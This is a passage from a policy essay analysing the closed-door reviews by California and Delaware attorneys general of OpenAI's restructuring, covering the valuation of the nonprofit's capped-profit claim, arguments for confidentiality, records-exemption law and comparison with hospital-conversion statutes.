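Public Citizen's estimates show how hard it was to value the nonprofit's rights from outside. In September 2024, the group valued the nonprofit's control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more, based on the company's reported valuation of $150 billion and the 20 to 30 percent premium that buyers commonly pay for control. It wanted separate compensation for the profits above the caps.

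A year later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen replied the next day that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between OpenAI's estimated value of $500 billion and what the company would be worth if the caps stayed. That minimum would be $150 billion if OpenAI were worth $350 billion with the caps, but only $50 billion if it were worth $450 billion. Public Citizen suspected that the right figure was above $100 billion, but it could not show this without knowing how the caps worked.

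The attorneys general could find out what the profits above the caps might be worth. In April, Not for Private Gain asked them to request all of OpenAI's internal analyses of the question. They may well have obtained the analyses, but they have not published them.

Even a careful official with every document would have to make assumptions that experts disagree about. Suppose the nonprofit's old claim would pay $5 trillion if OpenAI built AGI and nothing if it didn't. Ignoring the wait for the money, the claim is worth $50 billion if the chance of success is 1 percent and $250 billion if it is 5 percent. The nonprofit's $130 billion stake would look generous on the first assumption and poor on the second. If the appraisal were published, anyone could see which probability the appraiser had chosen and challenge it. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust both the official's honesty and her view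 of the future of AI.

None of this proves that the nonprofit got too little. Its stake was worth more than either minimum that critics had named, Public Citizen's $30 billion or the petition's $97.4 billion. The attorneys general may have bargained well, or the critics, who had never seen the caps, may have set their minimums too low.

### Reasons for voters and for later cases

Both attorneys general hold elected office, so voters are supposed to judge their work. Voters can read the conditions that Bonta obtained from OpenAI. But his staff might have concluded that the nonprofit was receiving full value, or they might have thought it was receiving too little and settled because they feared losing in court. Either conclusion could have produced the same MOU, and a voter might reasonably admire the first result and resent the second. With published findings, voters could learn which conclusion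 the staff reached.

Without hearings and published findings, people have had to ask for information. Two days after the closing, KPBS (2025) carried a report that described important questions about the safeguards as unanswered. OpenAI had not responded when CalMatters asked how the nonprofit would stay independent. In a July 2026 article for Fortune, the coalition's leaders cited the California office's reply to a public records request.

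Published reasons also help the people who handle the next case. The coalition told Bonta in its petition that the outcome would "yield key precedent" for charitable assets. It warned that other startups might copy OpenAI by starting as charities, using the tax advantages while small, and then turning the results into private wealth.

But a settlement without published reasons is a poor precedent. If another nonprofit laboratory wanted in 2029 to swap its claim on future profits for shares, its lawyers could see that OpenAI's nonprofit accepted 26 percent and a warrant. They couldn't see whether this was enough because the nonprofit kept control, because profits were unlikely ever to reach the caps, or because Delaware's adviser had put a low value on the old claim. They would have little idea whether 15 percent would be acceptable. The laboratory's critics and an attorney general in another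 state would be equally unsure what to object to.

This argument supports findings even for a deal negotiated entirely in private.

### Who would have spoken at a hearing

In its reply to the petition, OpenAI warned Bonta that the petitioners' positions echoed those of its competitors. This was partly true. In its January letter, the coalition called the arguments in Musk's lawsuit persuasive, and Musk had a competing AI company. The petition's minimum valuation came from a bid by Musk and other investors.

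The coalition's members also had their own interests. They wanted OpenAI's assets to go to independent charities, and many of them ran charities. The signatories included the heads of the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, both originally funded by health conversions. The petition did not ask for money for any particular group, and it said that recipients would need the skills and track record to pursue OpenAI's charitable purpose. Still, an official listening to these witnesses should have kept in mind that people who run foundations tend to favor creating more of them.

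However, keeping the review private did not keep such groups out. Meta wrote to Bonta, Musk applied to sue in the state's name, and the coalition filed a 29-page petition. Rivals and organized groups can afford lawyers to write for them. A hearing would have made it easier for everyone else to take part, and OpenAI could have answered its rivals in public. The attorneys general would still have made the decision, and they could have disregarded repetitive speeches and acted on any new facts.

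A more serious objection is that most speakers wouldn't have known enough to help. When a hospital is for sale, patients can explain what would happen if the emergency room closed. At a hearing on OpenAI, many people would probably have talked about their jobs or their children's use of ChatGPT. Those worries are reasonable but have little to do with how many shares a charity should get in exchange for its claim on capped profits.

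Some of the critics had the relevant expertise but lacked documents. The signatories of the April letter included Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics; Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book about public benefit corporations; and ten former OpenAI employees. Helen Toner, who was on the board that fired Altman, signed the August letter.

The organizers' follow-up letter of 12 May 2025 shows how the lack of public information affected their advice. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would keep control, but not what kind of control, and the operating agreement that set out the nonprofit's existing powers wasn't public. Not For Private Gain (2025) therefore worked out what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI promised nothing more. It warned that the PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first, and that the nonprofit might not even be able to dismiss them. The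 final terms let the nonprofit dismiss directors, but required directors to put the mission first only on safety and security. The letter may have helped to bring this about. Or the organizers may have focused on problems that the regulators were already fixing, while the profit caps, which they left out of their analysis, got less attention than they deserved.

Even the best-informed speakers at a hearing in the summer of 2025 would have had to guess at the terms, because they had only OpenAI's outline. To learn much from the public, the attorneys general would first have had to publish the proposed terms and at least a summary of the valuation, then give people a few weeks to read them.

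## The case for confidential negotiation

If Jennings and Bonta had published draft terms and a summary of the valuation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its rivals, including Meta, Google and Elon Musk, would have read them. The case for closed talks rests largely on how those readers could have used the information.

The attorneys general said very little in favor of secrecy. Bonta's office told CalMatters (2025) only that it had to protect the "integrity" of its investigation, and Jennings seems to have given no reason. OpenAI's lawyers came closer to making a case in their letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025. They praised the "cooperative dialogue" with both offices, warned that critics were repeating competitors' arguments, and described funding that depended on a prompt restructuring, but they did not ask him to keep the public out. The arguments about bargaining, candor and trade secrets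 come from research on settlements and from general reasoning, and neither office seems to have said whether they influenced its decision.

### Hiding the lowest acceptable offer

An attorney general who may have to sue has the same reason as any litigant to hide what she would settle for. Suppose Jennings's lawyers thought she would probably win in court but weren't sure, so she would accept as little as a 20 percent stake for the nonprofit. Suppose also that OpenAI would give up as much as 30 percent to avoid a lawsuit. Both sides would prefer any figure in between to a trial. At a valuation of $500 billion, each percentage point is worth $5 billion, so $50 billion depends on which side guesses the other's limit better. If Jennings published her adviser's valuation and her lawyers' doubts, OpenAI could work out that she would take 20 percent and offer 21 percent.

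Bonta may well have had doubts about how far his authority over OpenAI extended, a question OpenAI's lawyers had declined to discuss in their letter. If he had published findings on that question during the talks, OpenAI would have learned how strong he thought his case was.

Lucian Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984) sets out a standard economic model of this kind of bargaining, in which the defendant knows better than the plaintiff how likely it is to lose at trial. The plaintiff makes one offer, which a defendant with a weak case accepts. A defendant with a strong case refuses and goes to court, even though a different offer would have saved both sides the expense. OpenAI likewise knew far more than the attorneys general about its finances and prospects, so anything that persuaded it to share information made a sensible agreement more likely. But Bebchuk's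 model has only two parties, dividing money between themselves, and no beneficiaries with a claim to know the terms. It helps explain why Bonta wanted OpenAI's information, but it doesn't address whether he should have passed it on to the public.

Publicity can also help a negotiator. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who publicly commit to a demand are harder to talk down, because everyone can see how much backing down would hurt them. A union leader who has promised the members a large raise can't easily accept a small one, and the employer knows it. If Jennings had published an appraisal that put the nonprofit's old claim at 30 percent of the company, she could hardly have accepted 26 percent, and OpenAI would have had to offer more or go to court.

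So a regulator benefits from secrecy when its evidence is weaker than the company thinks, and from publicity when its evidence is strong. Outsiders can't tell which applied here, because neither office has published its evidence on value.

Research on charity regulation doesn't settle the matter either. Jennings and Bonta were following normal practice, as Carlson and Calder describe it. Even Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told CalMatters that California's office was "a serious regulator of nonprofits." But normal practice could be worse for charities than an open process. Finding out would require comparing similar deals handled in both ways, using valuations that private settlements tend to leave out.

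### Candor and trade secrets

To value the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps, the attorneys general needed to know how likely OpenAI was to build AGI, when it might do so, and how much it would spend to get there. Competitors would have wanted the same information. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on capital in 2025 and that Google had committed $75 billion to AI. If either company had learned that OpenAI expected a major advance in 2027, or was about to run short of computing power, it could have changed its plans to take advantage.

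OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Musk, which was heading for a jury trial in spring 2026. His lawyers could have quoted anything OpenAI's executives said at a public hearing, so any competent lawyer would have advised the executives to say as little as possible. In a private meeting, someone from OpenAI could admit, for example, that its safety committee was short of staff, and the attorneys general could then ask for a condition to fix the problem.

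This reason for privacy still applies now that the deal has closed. Under the MOU, senior people from the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. If Bonta published what OpenAI told him in 2025, the people at those meetings might become more guarded.

However, OpenAI had another reason to be candid, since it could have lost Bonta's promise not to object if it hid a serious weakness. That incentive applied whether or not the public read OpenAI's answers.

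A critic can also reply that officials could remove the secrets and publish the rest. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), a California Supreme Court case, a newspaper sought a sheriff's files on deputies who had beaten a man during a drug raid. The trial judge read the files in private, released 10 documents in full and 28 with parts removed, and withheld 29. Higher courts rejected his order on legal grounds, but his review showed that a careful reader can separate the secrets in such a file from the rest.

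Redaction would work less well for the valuation of OpenAI's profit caps, because the valuation consists mostly of sensitive forecasts. If Jennings removed the probability of reaching AGI and the expected profits, readers could not check the resulting figure. She could instead publish what the old claim would be worth under several probabilities, without revealing which one OpenAI believed.

### Rivals and their motives

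OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many of its "most powerful detractors" stood to profit if the company faltered. They named Musk, whose AI company xAI had by then raised more than $12 billion, and called his group's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets a "sham bid." An open proceeding would have given such rivals a platform and let them put awkward questions on the record and, above all, cause delay.

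Meta had already tried to influence the review with a letter to Bonta on 12 December 2024. Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024) reports that Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" because startups could enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to make money. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's prediction of ventures "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable." The coalition of California nonprofits made much the same argument a few weeks later, so the argument was not merely a competitor's pretext. But a six-month delay would have helped Meta even if its argument was wrong.

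California refused to join the lawsuit against OpenAI brought by Musk, the company's rival. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote to Musk's lawyers on 14 April 2025 that his request did not serve the public interest. She wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use," whereas someone who sues in the state's name should generally have no personal stake in the result (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). Musk's lawyer replied that she had misunderstood his bid for OpenAI and that he did not want to buy it if it kept its nonprofit structure (Tong, Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). When Musk's side asked Noble to reconsider, she told them there was "no statutory basis" for it (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

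Noble's letter gives some support to OpenAI's warning, since a state official had also concluded that Musk, a competitor, was pursuing his own interests. But she reached that conclusion, and explained it in writing, without excluding him from the process. The danger from rivals is a better reason to protect documents than to prevent people from speaking.

On 9 September 2025, seven weeks before the deal closed, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk key planning documents about the restructuring. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk* that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the documents might influence future takeover bids by Musk or investments by Microsoft. Courts often restrict what a party may do with such documents, so this was not the same as publishing them. Still, the order gave a fierce competitor of OpenAI access to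 papers that the nonprofit's beneficiaries could not see.

OpenAI had less success finding out what its rivals were doing. In August, a magistrate judge made it wait for evidence about Musk's bid and any involvement by Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk had already tried to enlist the regulators against OpenAI.

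### The cost of delay

Tong reported in April that OpenAI had to complete its restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

A public process could have used up most of that time. If the attorneys general had published the terms on 13 October, the date of the second formal notice, accepted comments for 30 days, and taken another 30 to decide, they would have finished on 12 December. That would have left 19 days to negotiate a solution if someone had pointed out a serious flaw. The nonprofit would have shared in any damage from the loss of funding. If OpenAI's value had fallen by 10 percent, the nonprofit's $130 billion stake would have lost $13 billion.

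On the other hand, OpenAI and its investors had chosen the deadline themselves. If regulators treated every deadline like this as fixed, a company could shorten its own review by signing a funding agreement with an early one. The deadline also gave the attorneys general some leverage, since OpenAI had more to lose from waiting than they did. They could also have started sooner, with a month of public comment on the May outline in June. That would have done OpenAI very little harm, although people would have had less to comment on.

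Delay is therefore a fairly strong argument against opening a hearing in mid-October, but a weak argument against planning in the spring to hold one.

### What the secrecy laws allow

California's Public Records Act gives everyone a right to see government records unless an exemption applies. Under one exemption, *Government Code section 7923.600*, the Act "does not require the disclosure" of records of investigations by the attorney general's office. This lets Bonta refuse a request for them but does not forbid him to publish them. The First Amendment Coalition, a California open-government group, explains in *Asked and Answered* that an agency can choose to release the file of a closed investigation.

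The exemption has no expiry date. In *Williams*, the California Supreme Court unanimously held, against the newspaper, that the sheriff's files stayed protected after he had finished his investigations because the legislature had set no time limit. Four years later, the California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Rivero v. Superior Court* (1997) that the exemption "extends indefinitely." An agency also does not have to show that releasing a particular record would do harm, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Rackauckas v. Superior Court*. Federal agencies, by contrast, must show that release would cause one of six listed kinds of harm.

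An agency cannot hide an ordinary document by putting it in a folder marked "investigatory," and a judge can inspect the records privately to check that they belong there. Bonta's records on the restructuring would almost certainly pass that check. But the examples the judges gave in *Williams* came from police work, such as a business card that reveals an informant's name. Publishing a valuation of the nonprofit's shares would not endanger anyone's life. The law allows Bonta to withhold the valuation anyway, so his right to do so is little reason to think he should.

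A stricter rule may cover some of OpenAI's documents. Section 11183 of the Government Code restricts what state officials may reveal from records they obtain by investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. In a case about police records, Bonta's office argued in its *Return to Order to Show Cause* (2023) that this section "requires the Department to withhold" such records. The California Court of Appeal also described the section as a prohibition, although the people requesting the records won on that point. It is unclear whether Bonta used subpoenas in the OpenAI review. Lamerdin's December 2024 letter asked OpenAI for information, and the MOU refers to documents that OpenAI "provided." Even if the ban applies to some documents, Bonta could probably explain his decision without revealing their contents.

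He doesn't seem to have promised OpenAI secrecy either. The MOU has no confidentiality clause, and it rules out side agreements.

Bonta could also rely on a catch-all exemption, which applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. California's courts have used it to protect officials' internal deliberations, including a governor's appointment calendars in 1991. Memos from Bonta's staff about what the nonprofit should accept would be obvious candidates for the same protection. Nucci (2025), in *Public Interest in Nondisclosure is Greater than Public Interest in Disclosure*, argues that agencies use the exemption to avoid inconvenience or embarrassment, knowing that most people they refuse will never sue. Her evidence is mostly individual cases, including a refusal she received as a journalism intern, so it shows that abuse happens but not how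 often.

Delaware's Freedom of Information Act has much the same effect. Section 10002(o)(3) excludes investigatory files from the Act's definition of public records, so nobody has a right to see them under the Act, though the exclusion does not by itself prevent Jennings from publishing them. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) applied this exemption to a police report in September 2025, and its *Attorney General's Opinions* (2026) include a similar decision from October 2026 about recordings of a traffic stop. The Court of Chancery held in *News-Journal Co. v. Billingsley* (1980) that the protection continues after the investigation ends. Delaware also has an exemption for pending litigation, which Sussex County used to refuse a request that the Department (2026) reviewed in February 2026.

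Anyone refused access to Jennings's OpenAI files might also have to go to court to get an outside opinion. Her department reviews other state agencies' refusals of records requests, as a judge noted in a Delaware Courts opinion about a request for the department's own records. Those appeals go to the department's chief deputy, so someone appealing the department's own refusal would be asking one of its most senior officials to overrule it.

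Only one records request about OpenAI seems to have had its result publicly reported. In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California Attorney General Bonta had confirmed "an ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in reply to their coalition's request. They did not report receiving any records or say what he was investigating. It might have been the restructuring, which the coalition had asked him in May to revisit in light of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, 2026), but it might equally have been OpenAI's compliance with the MOU or the safety of ChatGPT.

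The exemption would still apply if the investigation were over, so the coalition's legal position would be little better. But the reply affects whether Bonta should publish voluntarily, because if he may still sue OpenAI over the same facts, he has a good reason not to show the company his evidence.

### Which reasons apply to hearings, valuation and findings

An argument for confidentiality may justify withholding some kinds of information better than others, so the table rates how well each argument justifies what the attorneys general actually did.

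| Reason | Who gave it | No hearing | No published valuation | No published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting an open investigation | California | Weak, since officials could listen without revealing evidence | Strong while a lawsuit is likely | Strong while a lawsuit is likely |
| Hiding the lowest acceptable offer | Settlement research | Moderate, since people would need to see draft terms | Strong until signing | Strong until signing |
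| Candor | General reasoning | Weak, since private meetings could continue | Moderate | Weak |
| Trade secrets | General reasoning | Weak | Strong for OpenAI's forecasts | Weak |
| Interference by rivals | OpenAI | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Cost of delay | OpenAI | Strong by October 2025 | Weak, since Delaware's adviser was already at work | Weak, since findings can follow the decision |

Critics can fairly reply that the bargaining argument mostly stopped applying on 27 October 2025, when California and OpenAI signed the MOU. OpenAI could not use Bonta's lowest acceptable offer against him after he had accepted a higher one. But other companies could use it in later negotiations. If an attorney general explained that 20 percent would have been enough, the next charity's lawyers could open with that figure. This is a problem for critics who want published reasons to serve as a precedent,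 because the same document would guide honest charities and help aggressive ones. The danger is probably small, though, because few future deals will involve capped profits in a company that hopes to build AGI.

If OpenAI had expected a hearing after a provisional agreement, it would have had a reason to hold back some concessions for a second round of talks. The attorneys general might then have started with a worse offer and used the hearing to recover concessions they could have won in private. Together, this risk and the deadline make the best argument against a late hearing. That argument is much weaker against inviting comments early, before anyone had made a final offer.

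The reasons for confidentiality are weakest for findings, with one exception that comes from the MOU. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him. If he had announced that his own staff had found the deal fair, OpenAI could later argue that he had relied on their work and that any false statement by the company had made no difference. A cautious lawyer might well have told him to write nothing. But he could have dealt with this by stating which facts came from OpenAI, which his staff had checked, and why he thought the conditions were enough. This would not have required him to reveal a forecast, a trade secret or the lowest offer he would have taken.

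## Whether the law required hearings or an appraisal for OpenAI

Bonta and Jennings could have published far more about OpenAI's restructuring than they did, but almost certainly no law required them to. California requires a public meeting when a nonprofit sells a hospital, but OpenAI doesn't run hospitals. Delaware's statute on health conversions doesn't mention hearings, even for hospitals. California's rules on appraisals and written reasons are also weaker than critics have suggested.

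### How California reviews a hospital sale

After a wave of health conversions, California's legislature wrote special rules for hospitals in Assembly Bill 3101 of 1996, now the *Health Facilities* article of the Corporations Code (sections 5914 to 5926). A nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility must notify the attorney general in writing, and get his written consent, before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company or gives up control of them. Parallel sections cover transfers to other nonprofits.

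The attorney general's regulation on these reviews, section 999.5, lists what the notice must contain. Under the 2015 text in the California Department of Justice's *Amendment of Health Facility Transaction Regulations*, the nonprofit must hand over complete copies of the proposed contracts, its board's reasons for the deal, every document about the value of the assets, any papers showing that directors or staff would gain personally, and any board minutes about the deal. It must post the material on its website within 24 hours of sending it to the attorney general. The nonprofit can ask to keep trade secrets and other sensitive material confidential, but it has to mark each item and explain why, and the attorney general decides. A notice and its supporting documents typically run to thousands of pages, according to the California Attorney General's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the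 amendments.

The attorney general must then hold at least one public meeting in the county where the facility is. He must announce it at least 14 days ahead in local newspapers and to the county's board of supervisors. Anyone may also send written comments. If the parties make a substantive change to the deal after the first meeting, he may hold another. He can waive the review, but only after holding a public meeting.

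The attorney general can hire experts at his sole discretion, and the nonprofit has to pay for them. Under the regulation, he must publish any report they write. For larger hospitals, he must also prepare a statement of how the deal would affect health care, and publish it at least 10 days before a public meeting.

Section 5917 lists what the attorney general should consider. Several factors could apply to any charity: whether the terms are fair and reasonable to the nonprofit, whether a private person would profit improperly, whether the parties have manipulated the assets' value downward, and whether the nonprofit would use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. He must also consider whether the price is fair market value, which the section defines as the most likely price in a competitive and open market where the buyer and seller are prudent and well informed and there is enough time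 to find offers. Other factors concern patients' access to care.

The attorney general has 90 days from receiving the notice to consent, refuse or consent with conditions, but the 90 days start only once he has substantially all the required information. He can take another 45 days in certain cases, for example if the parties substantially modify the deal after the first public meeting. He must give his decision in writing and provide a copy to anyone who asks.

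The California Legislature strengthened these rules in *Assembly Bill No. 651* (2017). The bill extended the deadline from 60 days to 90, required public notices in the languages that a facility's patients speak, and covered hospitals that had already closed. It also gave the attorney general express power to enforce his conditions in court.

The current text of the 1996 law doesn't require an independent assessment of fair market value, although the coalition that petitioned Bonta told him in January 2025 that it did. The attorney general must consider whether the price is fair, but he can do so without hiring an appraiser. The regulation lists nine factors that he "may" review in judging market value, including whether anyone has obtained a professional appraisal. The public is sure to see the nonprofit's own valuation documents, except for confidential parts, but may not see an independent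 valuation.

These sections also do not require findings. An attorney general could comply by sending the hospital a short letter that consents to the sale and lists his conditions. That letter might reveal as little about his reasoning as the MOU with OpenAI does.

### California's rule for other charities

Most charities face a much lighter rule. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5913*, a charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the disposal is part of its usual business. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75 percent of the assets' value and bars charities from splitting one deal into several to avoid it. The charity doesn't need the attorney general's consent, and he doesn't have to hold a meeting. If he objects, he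 has to negotiate or sue.

The California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* tells a charity to send a letter describing the deal, with the contract, board minutes and a financial statement. Depending on the assets, the office may then request an independent appraisal. A charity does need consent before it becomes a for-profit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit remained a nonprofit, so that rule would not have applied to the recapitalization even if OpenAI had incorporated in California.

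Section 5913 very probably doesn't apply to a Delaware charity. It covers any "corporation," which section 5046 of the California Corporations Code defines, for this part of the code, as a nonprofit public benefit corporation. Section 5060 limits "nonprofit public benefit corporation" to corporations that are organized under this part of the code or that another section makes subject to it. OpenAI's founders organized the nonprofit under Delaware law. By contrast, the hospital rules expressly include out-of-state nonprofits that run health facilities, so the legislature knew how to cover out-of-state nonprofits when it wanted to. The guide also describes the notice rules as applying to corporations "formed in California."

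The coalition countered, in the petition that the San Francisco Foundation posted, that California law can govern a nonprofit incorporated in another state if the nonprofit built up its assets in California and has little contact with the other state. It cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 decision by a California appeals court. The coalition may be right that California's standards apply to the conduct of OpenAI's directors, but that would not change the definition of a corporation in section 5046.

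The dates suggest that Bonta didn't treat section 5913 as binding either. OpenAI completed the restructuring only 18 days after its first formal notice. Bonta could have waived the rule in writing, but the MOU mentions neither section 5913 nor a waiver. He relies there on the Supervision Act, the state's general law on overseeing charities. Nobody on either side seems to have argued that this act requires a public hearing or an appraisal.

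The general regulations could still give the public access to the October notices. Under these regulations, a charity's notices and the attorney general's responses go into a public file at the state's charity registry, although he can leave out trade secrets and other confidential papers at the charity's request. The MOU doesn't identify the rule under which OpenAI gave notice in October, but if it was one of these, the notices should be in the file. The MOU is clearer about later changes. It requires the nonprofit to use section 328, which contains the public-file rule, when it notifies California of a plan such as giving up control of the PBC. The public should probably be able to read at least part of such a notice, though perhaps not before the deal closes.

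### Delaware's rules

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 455* enacted the Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversion Act in 2004. The current version, in the Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* subchapter, covers nonprofit hospitals, nursing homes, health insurers and similar organizations. They must notify the attorney general at least 180 days before closing a conversion. The original act said "within" 180 days before closing, so a notice sent the day before would have complied. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 156* (2018) corrected this.

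The attorney general determines how much of the organization's fair market value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, must approve the result. The public's share goes to a new foundation for health care. The governor appoints the foundation's directors, with the state senate's consent, from candidates nominated by a community committee. Nobody who was a director or manager of the old nonprofit when it submitted its plan may run the new foundation.

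The act doesn't mention a public hearing, but it is stricter about value than California's law because a judge has to approve the attorney general's figure. Under a separate chapter of the Delaware Code, *Health Planning and Resources Management*, anyone acquiring a nonprofit health facility also needs a certificate from a state board. The chapter's aim is "continuing public scrutiny" of changes in health care. The Urban Institute's *Requires Notice or Oversight* counts 32 states that regulate hospital conversions, including Arizona, whose law provides for a public hearing.

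In 2004, Delaware required notice only from health care organizations, although one part of its definition of a conversion mentioned disposing of control "of a charitable entity," which might seem to include OpenAI. Legislators removed those words well before OpenAI restructured.

Delaware seems to have no comparable statute for other charities. When the Delaware Department of Justice announced Jennings's decision on OpenAI, it cited her role as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries but named no statute. Her power over charitable assets comes largely from common law, which judges develop case by case, and the health conversion act expressly preserves that power. Common law lets her investigate and sue but doesn't set out a procedure for a review like this one.

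| | California health facilities | Other California charities | Delaware health organizations | Other Delaware charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the attorney general | Before any agreement | 20 days before disposing of substantially all assets | 180 days before closing | No general rule found |
| Consent | Required | Not required for a sale of assets | Court approves the value of the public's share | Not required, but the attorney general can sue |
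| Public hearing | At least one | Not required | Not required by the conversion act | Not required |
| Independent appraisal | Optional, but any expert report is public | Attorney general may request one | Attorney general sets the value | Optional |
| Written decision | Required, without a duty to give reasons | Not required | Not specified | Not required |
| Time to decide | 90 days, plus 45 in some cases | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | No deadline |
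| Covers OpenAI's nonprofit | No | Very probably not | No | Yes |

### If OpenAI had been a hospital

OpenAI told Bonta that its restructuring was not a conversion and would not change who controlled the business. That argument would probably have failed for a hospital. Section 5914, which doesn't use the word "conversion," applies when a nonprofit exchanges a material amount of its assets with a for-profit company, even if it keeps control. OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for shares and a warrant. Section 5914 also has no exception for deals with a nonprofit's own affiliates, though the parallel rule on transfers between nonprofits does. That weakens the argument OpenAI could have made that the nonprofit was only rearranging its interest in a company it already controlled.

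Under California's hospital rules, OpenAI's contracts and valuation documents would have been posted online in mid-October, with trade secrets removed. If Bonta had announced a public meeting on 13 October, he could have held it on 27 October, the day he signed the MOU. He would have had until 11 January 2026 to decide, or 25 February with an extension. Both dates fall after the end-of-year deadline for OpenAI's funding, but he could have decided sooner. The law therefore requires much less delay than its deadlines suggest, at least if the attorney general has already done most of the work, as Bonta's office presumably had.

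Delaware's health rules would have been much harder to fit into OpenAI's schedule. To close on 28 October, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 1 May 2025, four days before it announced the outline of its revised plan. Its existing directors would also have had to stay off the board of the foundation that received the money. However, Delaware's legislature wrote that rule for charities that sell their business and stop running it, and OpenAI's nonprofit was staying in charge.

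### Hearings by choice

Critics could reply, correctly, that the law didn't stop either attorney general from holding a hearing voluntarily. California's hospital rules don't limit what Bonta can do in other cases, and Delaware's act expressly preserves Jennings's other powers. Neither state's charity provisions prohibit a public meeting.

Both attorneys general also took steps that no statute seems to have required. Jennings hired an investment bank. Bonta published his agreement with OpenAI and confirmed his investigation while it was under way. So the fact that the law didn't require a hearing doesn't explain why neither held one.

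Bonta's office seems to have borrowed from the hospital law. The MOU lets him hire experts to review certain future deals and bill the nonprofit for "all actual, reasonable, direct costs incurred in reviewing, evaluating, and making the determination." Section 5919 of the hospital law has the same phrase, where "the determination" is the attorney general's decision whether to consent. The MOU doesn't describe any such decision, which suggests that someone copied the wording. Bonta's staff very likely consulted the hospital rules, but the MOU includes the clause on experts' fees without the public meeting or the duty to publish what the experts write.

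They may have been following the office's usual policy. According to the guide, investigations "and their findings are confidential" unless the attorney general takes formal enforcement action. The office also declines to discuss pending investigations, to protect both complainants and the charities they complain about. Treating charities alike is a respectable reason not to make an exception for OpenAI. But the policy is only guidance, and Bonta had already gone beyond it by publishing the MOU. He also had little secrecy to protect, since OpenAI's restructuring was widely known.

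A voluntary hearing would have had less legal force than one under the hospital rules, because OpenAI would not have needed Bonta's consent to complete the restructuring or had to post its contracts. But Bonta could have asked OpenAI to publish the terms and wait, and gone to court if it refused. OpenAI would probably have agreed to a short delay, because it badly wanted both attorneys general to promise not to object.

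Publishing an appraisal would have been simpler in some ways than holding a hearing, since it required no meeting and might not have delayed the deal. Jennings could have asked Moelis for a public version of its analysis that left out OpenAI's confidential forecasts. She and Bonta therefore had to use their own judgment about whether to publish an appraisal or hold a hearing, and they can't defend their choices just by pointing out that the hospital statutes didn't apply.

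### Whether the reasons for hospital rules apply to an AI company

Hospitals have special rules partly because they serve particular places. In the *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California Attorney General explained that the office needed to understand how a deal would affect the communities a facility serves, and that the public should be able to take part "in a meaningful way." A meeting in the facility's county is a good way to learn about those effects from patients.

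OpenAI has no equivalent community, since its mission covers all of humanity. Its employees come closest to having a patient's inside knowledge, but many owned shares in the company and might have said little at a public meeting.

Hospitals also provide services that people can't do without. The preamble to the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 313* of 2026 links private equity takeovers of hospitals to staff cuts, lost services and closures. The enacted version bars for-profit buyers from taking control of Delaware's nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028. California's attorney general has a policy of requiring a hospital's new owner to maintain essential services for at least five years.

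OpenAI's restructuring didn't threaten to take ChatGPT away from anyone, and people who disliked the new owner's terms could switch to a competitor. The closest parallel to a local hospital closing its emergency room is a safety risk, such as the release of a dangerous AI model. Patients can at least see that the emergency room has closed, but people affected by the release might never learn how OpenAI decided on it. That gives an attorney general more reason to question the company's safety staff closely than to hold a public hearing.

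One concern behind the Delaware bill does fit OpenAI well. Its sponsors worried that private equity firms would gradually gain influence over a hospital through minority stakes and rights to appoint directors or executives, without a full conversion. Public Citizen's first letter to Bonta about OpenAI had raised a similar worry. A regulator who waits for a deal that everyone calls a conversion may therefore start reviewing too late.

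The best argument for treating OpenAI like a hospital is the risk that the charity gets too little for its assets. Delaware's legislators gave this reason in the preamble to their 2004 act, writing that health conversions were moving charitable assets into private hands on a scale unprecedented in American history, and that the assets should benefit the state's citizens. Public Citizen made the connection to OpenAI in September 2024, calling the conversion of Blue Cross of California "perhaps the key precedent." The sums are far larger in OpenAI's case, so the public could lose far more.

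The price is also harder to check in OpenAI's case. A hospital appraiser can compare sales of similar hospitals, and California's regulation points to competing offers and the seller's efforts to find buyers. Nobody else was selling a claim on an AI company's profits above a cap, and the best-known outside offer was the disputed bid from Musk's group. Outside experts therefore have more reason to check an appraisal of OpenAI's assets than one of a hospital.

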